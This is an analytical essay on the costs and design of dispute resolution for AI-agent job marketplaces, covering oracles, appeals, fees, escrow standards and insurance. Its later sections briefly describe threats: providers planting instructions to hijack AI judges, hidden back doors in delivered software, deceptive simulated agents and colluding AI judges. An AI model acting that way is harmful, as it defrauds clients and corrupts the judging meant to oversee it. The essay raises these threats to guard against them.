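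A second dispute takes much longer, with a median of between 2.8 and 3.7 days from that dispute to settlement. The vote may have ended somewhat earlier, because the data include only the time when the oracle recorded the settlement. Polymarket tells users to expect four to six days in total, including a debate of 24 to 48 hours before the vote. This longer estimate leaves some room for failed votes. Polymarket Guide reports that the worst case so far rolled over three times, which would add about six days.

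Of the 1,604 disputes in Nechepurenko's data, 1,403 led to a fresh request and 198, about one in eight, were settled without one. A fresh request saves time but not labor, because UMA's voters still have to rule on the disputed answer.

The interest on a short delay is small. At 10 percent a year, the rate assumed in all the calculations below, delaying $1,000 by four days costs $1.10. In the Reality.eth example, bonds of $20,470 would cost at most $62 in interest over 11 days. An Augur fork over $1,000 would cost much more, roughly $16,000 in interest, because the two sides would lock about $492,000 for up to four months.

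Delay can cost a provider more than interest if it needs the money to start its next job. Traders in a disputed market can sell their positions instead of waiting, but a provider has no market in which to sell its claim to $1,000. Jia and colleagues found trades within 24 hours of the first dispute in 2,347 of 2,358 disputed markets, and the median wait for the first trade was an hour.

UMA suggests a "designated waiter" for users who can't wait. Its example is Across, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, where a relayer pays the user almost at once and then waits several hours for the system to reimburse it. A financier could do the same for agents by paying the provider on delivery and collecting from escrow later. Three days' interest on $1,000 is 82 cents. But if 1 percent of jobs end in a dispute and providers lose half of those, the financier also loses an average of $5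 per job, or $50 if 10 percent do. The financier's fee would depend mostly on the provider's record, so new providers would pay the highest fees.

### The bill for three jobs

The expected cost per job is

*C* = *d*(*c*₁ + *a*₁*c*₂ + *a*₁*a*₂*c*₃ + …) + *I*,

where *d* is the share of jobs that end in a dispute, *c*₁ is the cost of a first verdict, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the costs of later rounds, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the shares of verdicts that somebody appeals, and *I* is the average interest on locked money.

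The table allows one appeal per dispute and assumes that losers appeal 20 percent of first verdicts. The closest measured figure is from Polymarket, where 17 percent of replacement requests led to another dispute. AI judges give the first verdict, and five people hear the appeal. The table includes assumed costs for their fees and both sides' evidence. The provider posts a bond of half the price on every job, and a challenger posts the same amount.

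The waiting times come from Stone's draft protocol for agents' disputes. The client has 3 days to object to a job worth up to $1,000 and 14 days for a larger one. Disputed money is assumed to stay in escrow for the full 7 or 21 days in the draft's schedule.

| | $20 job | $1,000 job | $100,000 job |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict (assumed) | $1 | $50 | $2,000 |
| Appeal (assumed) | $35 | $250 | $10,000 |
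| **1% of jobs disputed** | | | |
| Verdicts and appeals, per job | $0.08 | $1.00 | $40 |
| Interest, per job | $0.03 | $1.25 | $579 |
| Total as a share of the price | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| **10% of jobs disputed** | | | |
| Verdicts and appeals, per job | $0.80 | $10.00 | $400 |
| Interest, per job | $0.03 | $1.45 | $614 |
| Total as a share of the price | 4.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

For the $100,000 job, waiting costs more than disputing even when one job in ten ends in a dispute, because every provider has to wait. Cutting the window from 14 days to three would save about $450 per job, while making judges and evidence free would save only $40 at the lower dispute rate. UMA advises longer windows when a lot of money is at stake, the question needs thought and nobody urgently needs the payment. A large software order fits the first two conditions well, but the provider may need the payment urgently.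 Paying most of the price immediately and holding back the rest for two weeks would be a reasonable compromise.

For the $20 job, an average dispute costs $8. Appeals account for $7 of that, although only one dispute in five is appealed.

The table leaves out wrong verdicts. They transfer money between the parties rather than use it up, but the party that should have won still loses it. If we assume that 10 percent of final verdicts are wrong, then at the lower dispute rate they send an average of $1 per $1,000 job to the wrong party, as much as the disputes themselves cost. For the $100,000 job, the average is $100, compared with $40 for verdicts and appeals, which is a good reason to spend more on judging large jobs.

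### What an appeal buys

Nechepurenko's data on Polymarket's managed oracle up to November 2025 gives a rough idea of how often a challenge changes the answer. It records 144 disputes and 86 first proposals that differed from the settled answer. Only a disputed proposal can differ, so challengers overturned at least 60 percent of the proposals they disputed. Many of those proposals may just have come too early. If the true rate was close to 60 percent, the average challenger lost money on the bonds alone, even with a $375 prize for winning, so many challengers probably had bets to protect.

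These were challenges to a proposer's claim, not appeals against a judge's verdict. UMA's record can't show how often a second vote would have changed the result, because its votes can't be appealed.

A high reversal rate is poor evidence that appeals are working, because many reversals can replace a right verdict with a wrong one. Suppose each judge is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. A panel of three then reaches the right verdict 78 percent of the time, and a panel of five 84 percent. If every loser appeals from the smaller panel to the larger one, the larger panel reverses 31 percent of verdicts. It corrects a mistake in 18 percent of all cases and introduces one in 13 percent, so about two in five reversals are wrong.

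The second panel raises accuracy by a net 5.3 percentage points. On a $1,000 job, that gain is worth $53, but the appeal costs $250. If every loser appeals, the extra accuracy covers the cost of the second panel only when the job is worth at least about $4,700.

The loser, however, compares its own costs with the whole $1,000. Suppose it pays a $150 panel fee, refundable if it wins, and spends $50 on evidence. With a 31 percent chance of success, appealing is profitable on average for any job worth more than about $500. For jobs worth between $500 and $4,700, the average loser gains by appealing, but the two parties together spend more than the improvement in accuracy is worth.

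Appeals look much better if only wronged parties use them. The second panel then corrects 84 percent of the wrong verdicts it hears and has no correct ones to overturn. A $250 appeal is worthwhile for jobs above about $300, and a $35 appeal for jobs above $42. For the $20 job, either appeal costs more than the mistake, even if the verdict is certain to be wrong and the appeal certain to correct it. The marketplace would do better to refund the client and pay the provider too, at a cost of $20. It would have to limit how often anyone could receive this money, since the parties could otherwise invent disputes and share it.

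All these thresholds are somewhat too high, because they leave out deterrence. A provider who expects a second panel to correct wrong verdicts has less to gain from cheating on the next job.

Changing the voting rule can also make appeals more useful. Stone's draft sets a quorum of four out of five for appeals. If that means four judges must agree to overturn a verdict, the reversal rate in the model falls to 14 percent, and only about one reversal in six is a mistake. The net gain rises to nine points because the rule gives some weight to the first panel's opinion. But a wronged party wins its appeal only 53 percent of the time. If both panels consist of AI judges that tend to make the same mistakes, appeals under either voting rule would correct fewer errors than in the model.

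### Fees that deter the right people

The fee for an appeal should be low enough that a wronged party will appeal and high enough that a party that lost fairly will not. A $150 fee on a $1,000 job barely achieves this. A party that lost fairly has a 16 percent chance of a mistaken reversal, so it can expect to recover $163 by appealing. It can also expect to pay about $126 in fees and $50 for evidence, which is slightly more, so it should not appeal. A wronged party can expect to recover $837 at a cost of about $74, so it should appeal.

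Stone's draft would set the filing fee at 10 percent of the job's value and the appeal fee at one and a half times the filing fee. But it caps the filing fee at $1,000 for large jobs, so an appeal over a $100,000 job costs at most $1,500. A party that lost fairly could still gain about $12,600 on average by appealing, after paying this fee and spending $2,500 on evidence. Deterring such an appeal would take a fee of about $16,500.

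Many honest providers could not raise that much, even if they would probably get it back. Outside funding, which Kleros allows for appeals, can help. Suppose a funder advances the fee in return for a share of the money recovered. On the $1,000 job, a funder who can't tell whether the verdict was wrong needs about 34 percent. A funder who spends $100 to check the verdict and finds it was wrong needs 15 percent. On the $100,000 job, where the fee is $16,500 and the check costs $1,000, that share falls to 4 percent. High fees with outside funding may therefore work well for large jobs, because funders have a reason to turn away weak cases. For small jobs, the check costs too much relative to what the party could recover.

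Refunding fees to the winner also requires deciding who won. In Stone's example, an agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, for a client who meant Portland, Oregon, but wrote only "Portland". The panel returns $175 to the client and gives the rest to the other side. Because the client asked for a full refund, under the draft's rules it counts as having lost with a reasonable case and gets back only half of its $25 filing fee. The client ends up with $162.50, or $112.50 after counting an hour of preparation at $50. Refunding the fee in proportion to the amount recovered would be fairer, and here would return $17.50.

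Other parts of the schedule encourage the parties to end a dispute early. A client who withdraws before the evidence stage gets 75 percent of the fee back, and one who withdraws later gets 25 percent. A client who loses without offering any new evidence forfeits the whole fee. The draft also limits evidence to 20 files and 10 megabytes, which reduces the cost of reading it but leaves little room for video of ten test purchases.

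Parties can also use cheap appeals to stall. A client has less reason to stall with escrow than with an unpaid invoice, because it can't use the money in the meantime. But stalling can still pressure a provider that is short of cash into accepting $800 today instead of $1,000 in three weeks. Stone suggests limiting each party's filings to 0.5 percent of its transactions over 30 days. Read literally, this would bar anyone with fewer than 200 jobs a month from filing, including the client who ordered one web shop. If 1 percent of a large client's jobs were faulty, it could contest only half of the faulty ones. Raising the fee for parties that keep losing would target stalling more accurately.

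### Cards, platforms and arbitration

In card payment disputes, the seller bears most of the cost. A client unhappy with a purchase asks its bank to reverse the charge, and the seller must answer with evidence or lose the money. The client normally pays nothing to complain, while the seller usually owes its payment company a fee. This is almost the opposite of a bonded challenge. It protects a client that has only $100, but does little to deter one that received a good web shop and wants it for free, because in the model above a free complaint is worth making if it has any chance of success.

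A marketplace can also have its own staff decide disputes. Assuming an employee costs $40 an hour and spends half an hour on each dispute, each one costs $20. If 10 percent of jobs are disputed, that adds $2 to the average job. A commission on a $1,000 job easily covers this, but $2 is a tenth of the price of a $20 job. The parties don't have to post bonds or persuade hundreds of voters, but they have to trust a company that may favor whichever side brings it more business.

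Kalshi works much this way, with an Outcome Review Committee for ambiguous cases. Kota considers this fast and accountable but doubts that it can handle thousands of markets at once. Kota's study can't measure how often Kalshi is wrong, because it treats Kalshi's own verdicts as correct.

Commercial arbitration is slower. The American Arbitration Association projects that its AI arbitrator will take up to 45 days to issue an award. On $100,000, an award in 45 days instead of 75 saves about $820 in interest. Also assuming the case would otherwise cost $10,000, the association's expected saving would be $3,500 to $4,500. Reducing labor therefore saves several times as much money as reducing time. Neither saving makes the procedure affordable for a dispute over a $1,000 web shop.

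Arbitration can justify its price when a client's losses exceed the money held in escrow. An escrow can return only the money locked in it, so a client who lost $5,000 in sales to a broken checkout recovers at most the $1,000 payment and part of the provider's bond. An arbitrator can award the full $5,000 if the contract allows it, and a court can enforce the award against the company that runs the agent.

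## How systems for AI agents combine these mechanisms

No single mechanism suits both a $20 job and a $100,000 one, so designers of systems for agents combine several. The work usually counts as accepted unless the client objects. A cheap judge hears the objection, and some designs allow an appeal to a more expensive one. Most of these combined systems have been proposed but not built.

### Bonds, then a panel, then reputation

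Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a process that begins with a bonded claim, which the client can challenge by posting a bond of the same size. A program tries to settle the dispute. If it can't, a panel of human experts or AI agents rules, and the contract releases or slashes the money.

Reputation is the last tier, and it has no deadline. If a fault in the web shop appears after the payment is final, the client can't recover the $1,000, but the fault still lowers the provider's score. If a repair costs $150 and the provider makes $600 on a typical job, it is better off repairing the shop for free when a bad mark would lose it more than a quarter of one future job. A provider that can start again under a new name doesn't have this incentive.

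Under the framework, clients are supposed to split a task until they can check every part, so that disputes don't reach the panel. This works for price calculations and scripted purchases, but less well for requirements like "looks professional", which clients still can't check after dividing the task. Parts that pass separately can also fail when combined.

Agents also hire other agents. Suppose the provider pays a subcontractor $200 for the payment page. Under the framework, the client claims against the provider, who then claims against the subcontractor. But the subcontractor's challenge window can easily close before the client objects. If the subcontractor delivers on Monday with a three-day window, its payment is final by Thursday. The provider delivers the whole shop on Friday, the client objects on Sunday, and the provider may lose $1,000 with no way to recover the $200. Each subcontract's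 window should therefore outlast the window of the job above it. For long chains, the framework proposes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything below it or stop and ask a person for new authority.

### Arbiters named in advance

Stone's draft Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol is closer to ordinary arbitration. It uses no staked tokens, and its filing fees are in dollars. The parties accept a list of arbitrators when they deploy their agents, before any dispute arises. In the draft's sample criteria, a client's silence counts as approval.

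The price of the job determines who decides a dispute. The lowest-priced jobs settle immediately and have no dispute procedure. For other jobs up to $1,000, a panel of AI judges has four hours to rule. Above that, human arbitrators have 24 hours and can call for legal review. Either party can appeal to a panel of five, whose ruling is final.

Only the person or company behind an agent can file a dispute. An agent that notices a fault can raise a flag, but the flag lapses if the agent's owner doesn't act within 72 hours, or 14 days for larger jobs. This fits the law, which doesn't treat agents as parties, but it gives up some of the agents' speed. If an employee who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes on each flag, confirming one costs $5, a quarter of the price of a $20 job. Owners can appoint a delegate, such as a compliance team, to file for them, which saves the owner's time, but the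 delegate still has to do the work.

Arbitrators receive 2 percent of the job's value, with a minimum of 50 cents, from the losing party's escrow, which comes to $20 for the web shop. The draft doesn't require a deposit from the provider, so it is unclear where the money comes from when the provider loses. Arbitrators don't put up a stake either, but a dishonest one risks losing its place on the list, which Stone's own company, SwarmSync, would maintain.

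The draft selects arbitrators with a random function that takes the hash of the dispute filing as its input. Anyone can check the draw afterwards, but only the holder of the function's secret key can predict it. If a fifth of the arbitrators are corrupt, about 10 percent of panels of three will have a corrupt majority. A filer colluding with the key holder could test 20 wordings of the filing before submitting it, and would have an 89 percent chance of finding one that draws such a panel. Using a random number that nobody knows until after the filing is submitted would prevent this.

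Arbitrators must also look up earlier rulings on similar contracts and either follow them or explain the difference. This would provide published reasons for their decisions, which UMA's votes lack.

Stone says about 40 percent of Kleros's cases depend on ambiguous terms, but cites no data for this. The draft calls for a 90-day trial before launch and a design review if fewer than 60 percent of disputes resolve automatically by day 60. It reports no results yet. Two dissents in the draft estimate the chance that a typical order contains good enough criteria, one at 35 to 45 percent and the other at 25 percent. If they are right, arbitrators will have far more work than the design assumes.

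### BNB Chain's two evaluators

ERC-8183 doesn't specify who evaluates the work, and the blockchain network BNB Chain has tried two approaches. In March, BNB Chain's *BNBAgent SDK* (2026) announced a software kit on a test network that sent disputed jobs to UMA's token holders. By late April, BNB Chain's *APEX v1 · Design* (2026) described a short list of approved voters instead. UMA's $250 fee may have been part of the reason, since it would exceed the price of many agents' jobs. BNB Chain's documentation, also titled *BNBAgent SDK*, calls the new arrangement "UMA-style", although UMA's voters aren't involved.

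In the newer version, a dispute window opens when the provider submits the work (three days in the design document's example). If the client does nothing, anyone can trigger the payment once the window closes. The client can dispute for free, which lets the approved voters vote to reject the work. Three votes to reject return the money to the client. If there are fewer than three when the window closes, the provider gets paid.

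That last rule fixes a fault that an audit found. Without it, any client could have disputed good work for free, waited for the job to expire and taken a refund. But the rule also makes an honest client depend on voters who, in this version, receive no pay and have no stake. BNB Chain recommends having at least three times as many voters as the quorum, which means nine in the example. If each independently has a 30 percent chance of examining a bad web shop and voting against it in time, there is a 54 percent chance that at least three will.

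Neither side posts a bond, so a provider who cheats risks only the payment. At the costs given earlier, honest work pays better only if clients recover their money for more than 40 percent of bad shops. If clients dispute 70 percent of bad shops and voters reject 54 percent of the disputed ones, clients recover their money for 38 percent, which is below that threshold. Paying the voters would probably help more than adding names to the list.

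Voters have the same deadline as the client, so a client who objects in the last hour leaves voters at most an hour to examine the shop. Most people couldn't test ten phones in that time. A new voting period after an objection, as in UMA, would be better.

Three corrupt voters could reject one job after another so that a client gets the work for free. The administrator could do the same by adding three addresses during a dispute, because the contract fixes the quorum when a dispute starts but apparently not the list of voters. The design makes this harder by requiring several people to approve such changes.

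The kit fixes some weaknesses of a plain ERC-8183 escrow. Silence no longer favors the client, the platform's fee can't exceed 10 percent, and the contract rejects a submission if the dispute window would run past the job's expiry. The provider must still collect payment before the job expires, because after that the client can claim a refund first.

BNB Chain (2026) launched the kit on its main network on 18 May. The announcement gives no figures for jobs or disputes, so it is evidence that the software is available but not that it decides cases well.

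| Design | First decision | Who can object | Last decision about the money | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Intelligent AI Delegation* | Accepted unless challenged | The client, with a matching bond | A panel of experts or AI agents | Proposal |
| Stone | Programmed checks or the client's silence | The client's owner, for a fee | Five arbitrators, on appeal | Draft |
| BNB Chain, March 2026 | Accepted unless challenged | The client | UMA's token holders | Test network |
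| BNB Chain, newer version | Accepted unless challenged | The client, for free | Approved voters; payment if too few vote | Main network |

### Registries and validators

A client also needs to find out how earlier jobs went. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specifies three public registries for agents, which cover identity, feedback and validation. To use the validation registry, an agent's owner names a validator and points it to the work. The validator answers with a number from 0 to 100 and can change it later.

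The registry records the validator's answer without checking it. Since the provider's side chooses the validator, a score of 100 for the web shop may only show that the provider chose a lenient one. The standard leaves validators' pay and penalties to other systems. An escrow could use the registry safely if the client and the provider agreed on the validator beforehand. A companion standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, checks an agent's code, website and wallet and produces a risk score, also from 0 to 100. These checks could expose a dangerous provider, but they don't cover the job itself.

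GenLayer is a blockchain whose validators use language models to judge questions as part of reaching consensus. One validator proposes an answer, such as whether the shop meets a criterion, and others use their own models to decide whether to accept it. A party can appeal to a larger group. This resembles Kleros's appeals with models as the jurors, so errors the models share limit how much a larger group can improve the answer.

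### What an authorization record settles

Payment networks are building records for a different dispute, in which the client says it never approved the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed "mandates" that cover the client's intent, the cart and the payment, and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent has a similar purpose. Stone's draft links its arbitration terms to Google's mandates.

In Stone's hotel example, such a record could prove that the client authorized a $250 room in "Portland", but not whether the client meant Oregon or Maine. For the web shop, it could prove that the client agreed to pay $1,000 for a shop that works on mobile. It would also stop either side from changing the wording later, but somebody would still have to try the checkout on a phone to see whether it works.

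A genuine record can also misrepresent what the client wanted. A confused or compromised agent might write an order its owner never intended and sign it with a valid key. Stone treats this problem as unsolved for all but the largest jobs.

### Cheap identities and fast complaints

Most mechanisms for judging work assume that a participant would lose something by leaving, but agents can leave and lose almost nothing. BNB Chain pays the transaction fee for registering a new agent, and according to ERC-8004's security notes, fake identities can inflate an agent's reputation.

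A provider can build a record by hiring itself. It loses only the platform fee, because the rest of the money returns to the same owner. With the 5 percent fee in BNB Chain's example, 20 completed jobs cost $10 in fees at $10 each, and $1,000 at $1,000 each. A score should therefore give more weight to higher-priced jobs, and preferably count only jobs from clients known to be independent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent can also improve its record in a way that looks honest, by accepting only easy jobs.

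*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) instead proposes tying every agent to a responsible human owner. Agents write the working rules as smart contracts, software carries them out, and people judge. Penalties reach the owner, who can't escape them by creating another agent. This seems to be the most direct remedy for disposable identities, but somebody has to verify the owners, and a cheat can pay someone else to register.

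Agents are also much faster and cheaper challengers than people. This helps a client with a bad shop, as in the bonded-claim example, where a check cost little, but it also helps a dishonest client. A small fee therefore matters more when complaining takes no effort. Suppose an agent disputes 1,000 good $20 jobs and the judges wrongly reject 2 percent of them. If disputes are free, the agent recovers $400 that it should have paid. Under Stone's schedule, each complaint costs $2 and winners get their fee back, so the agent would forfeit up to $1,960 on the other 980.

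### Gaps in the rules and collusion

A capable provider may also search for work that satisfies the criteria and still harms the client. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists the threat of a finished product with a hidden back door. The web shop could pass every test purchase and send card numbers to a stranger six months later. By then, a challenge window of a few days would have closed and the bond would no longer be in place. The paper also warns that providers may plant instructions in their work to hijack an AI judge.

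Ruan and Zhang cite La Serenissima, a 2025 simulation of an economy in which 31.4 percent of agents behaved deceptively. But deception by one agent isn't collusion, and a simulated economy is weak evidence about a market with real money and penalties. Ruan and Zhang designed their own experiment to test whether agents that answer to different owners cooperate in groups of 50 to 1,000.

Collusion between AI judges would be hard to recognize because honest models also make many of the same mistakes, and two judges that run the same model may nearly always agree without colluding. A provider that uses the same model can also predict their verdict without contacting them. Stone's suggestion to watch for pairs of arbitrators who rule alike too often could therefore flag honest judges. Stone also suggests choosing judges from different companies and auditing a random sample of rulings with an independent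 panel. These steps are more useful because they reduce or measure errors whatever their cause.

### When the agent has no money

A verdict does little for the winner if the losing agent has no funds. Escrow protects the client's payment, but a client can lose more than that. *ERC-8210*, a draft extension of ERC-8183, opens with the example of an agent that orders a $10,000 data analysis and never receives it. The escrow returns the fee but doesn't cover the value of whatever depended on the analysis.

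The draft lets a provider lock its own money against a particular job. If the job fails, the client files a claim and a "resolver" decides whether to pay it. No pool of other people's money backs the promise. For the web shop, the provider might lock $5,000 to cover lost sales. At 10 percent a year, locking that sum for 30 days costs $41 in interest, which is a small cost but helps only if the provider already has the $5,000.

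The cover gives clients a new reason to cheat. A job counts as failed if it is rejected or expires, so a client who secretly controls the evaluator could reject a good shop, take back the $1,000 and then claim the $5,000 as well. The resolver would see a rejected job on the ledger and might have no evidence that the rejection was false. The draft also covers disputes over the evaluator's decision, but a provider can hardly recover its loss from its own collateral, so the client or the evaluator would need to have locked money too.

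*ERC-8210 v2 Progress Update* (2026) reports code for a separate type of cover against collusion between roles, and for an outside check on whether the parties are independent. The developers were considering whether to treat similar behavior as a sign of common control, which would need care because agents with unrelated owners may behave alike just because they run on the same model. In July the specification was still waiting for approval as a draft.

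Resolvers also need a reason to rule honestly. A proposal in the *ERC-8210* discussion would require the first resolvers to stake at least five times the largest claim they may decide. By Sun and colleagues' formula for bribes, a resolver with $5,000 at stake has reason to refuse a bribe on a $1,000 claim if false rulings are penalized more than 20 percent of the time. The proposal would allow challenges to every ruling, so whether that rate is realistic depends on who hears the challenges.

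*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which brings in an outside underwriter. Escrow is enough for jobs that risk only the fee. When the agent handles the client's money, the underwriter can charge a premium, demand collateral from the provider and promise to reimburse the client.

In their example, a client wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The service fee is $2, the premium 20 cents and the provider's collateral $1. If the whole $10 disappears and the underwriter keeps the collateral, the underwriter loses $9, so the premium covers its losses only if that happens less than about 2.2 percent of the time. The collateral alone wouldn't deter theft, because a provider able to divert the money would gain $9 after losing its collateral, compared with at most $2 for honest work. Deterring theft would require more than $8 in collateral,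 unless the underwriter could pursue the provider's operator or the provider valued its future business.

Insurance still needs an evaluator to decide whether the job failed and whether the policy covers the failure, so a vague contract now leads to a dispute over the insurance claim. The web shop would probably count as a fee-only job, even though a broken checkout could cost the client $5,000 in sales. The parties would need *ERC-8210*'s collateral or a separate policy to cover that loss.

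If the client declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, Hua and colleagues let the job proceed only if a human client signs an acceptance of the full risk. The signature makes clear who bears the risk, but it doesn't protect the client. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns against putting people into a chain of agents just to absorb blame for decisions they can't really control, and an owner who approves 200 such notices a day is close to that position. The agent's operator usually knows more about how often the agent fails and can spread the losses over many jobs, so the operator seems the better party to bear them by default. A client could still accept the risk in return for a lower price.
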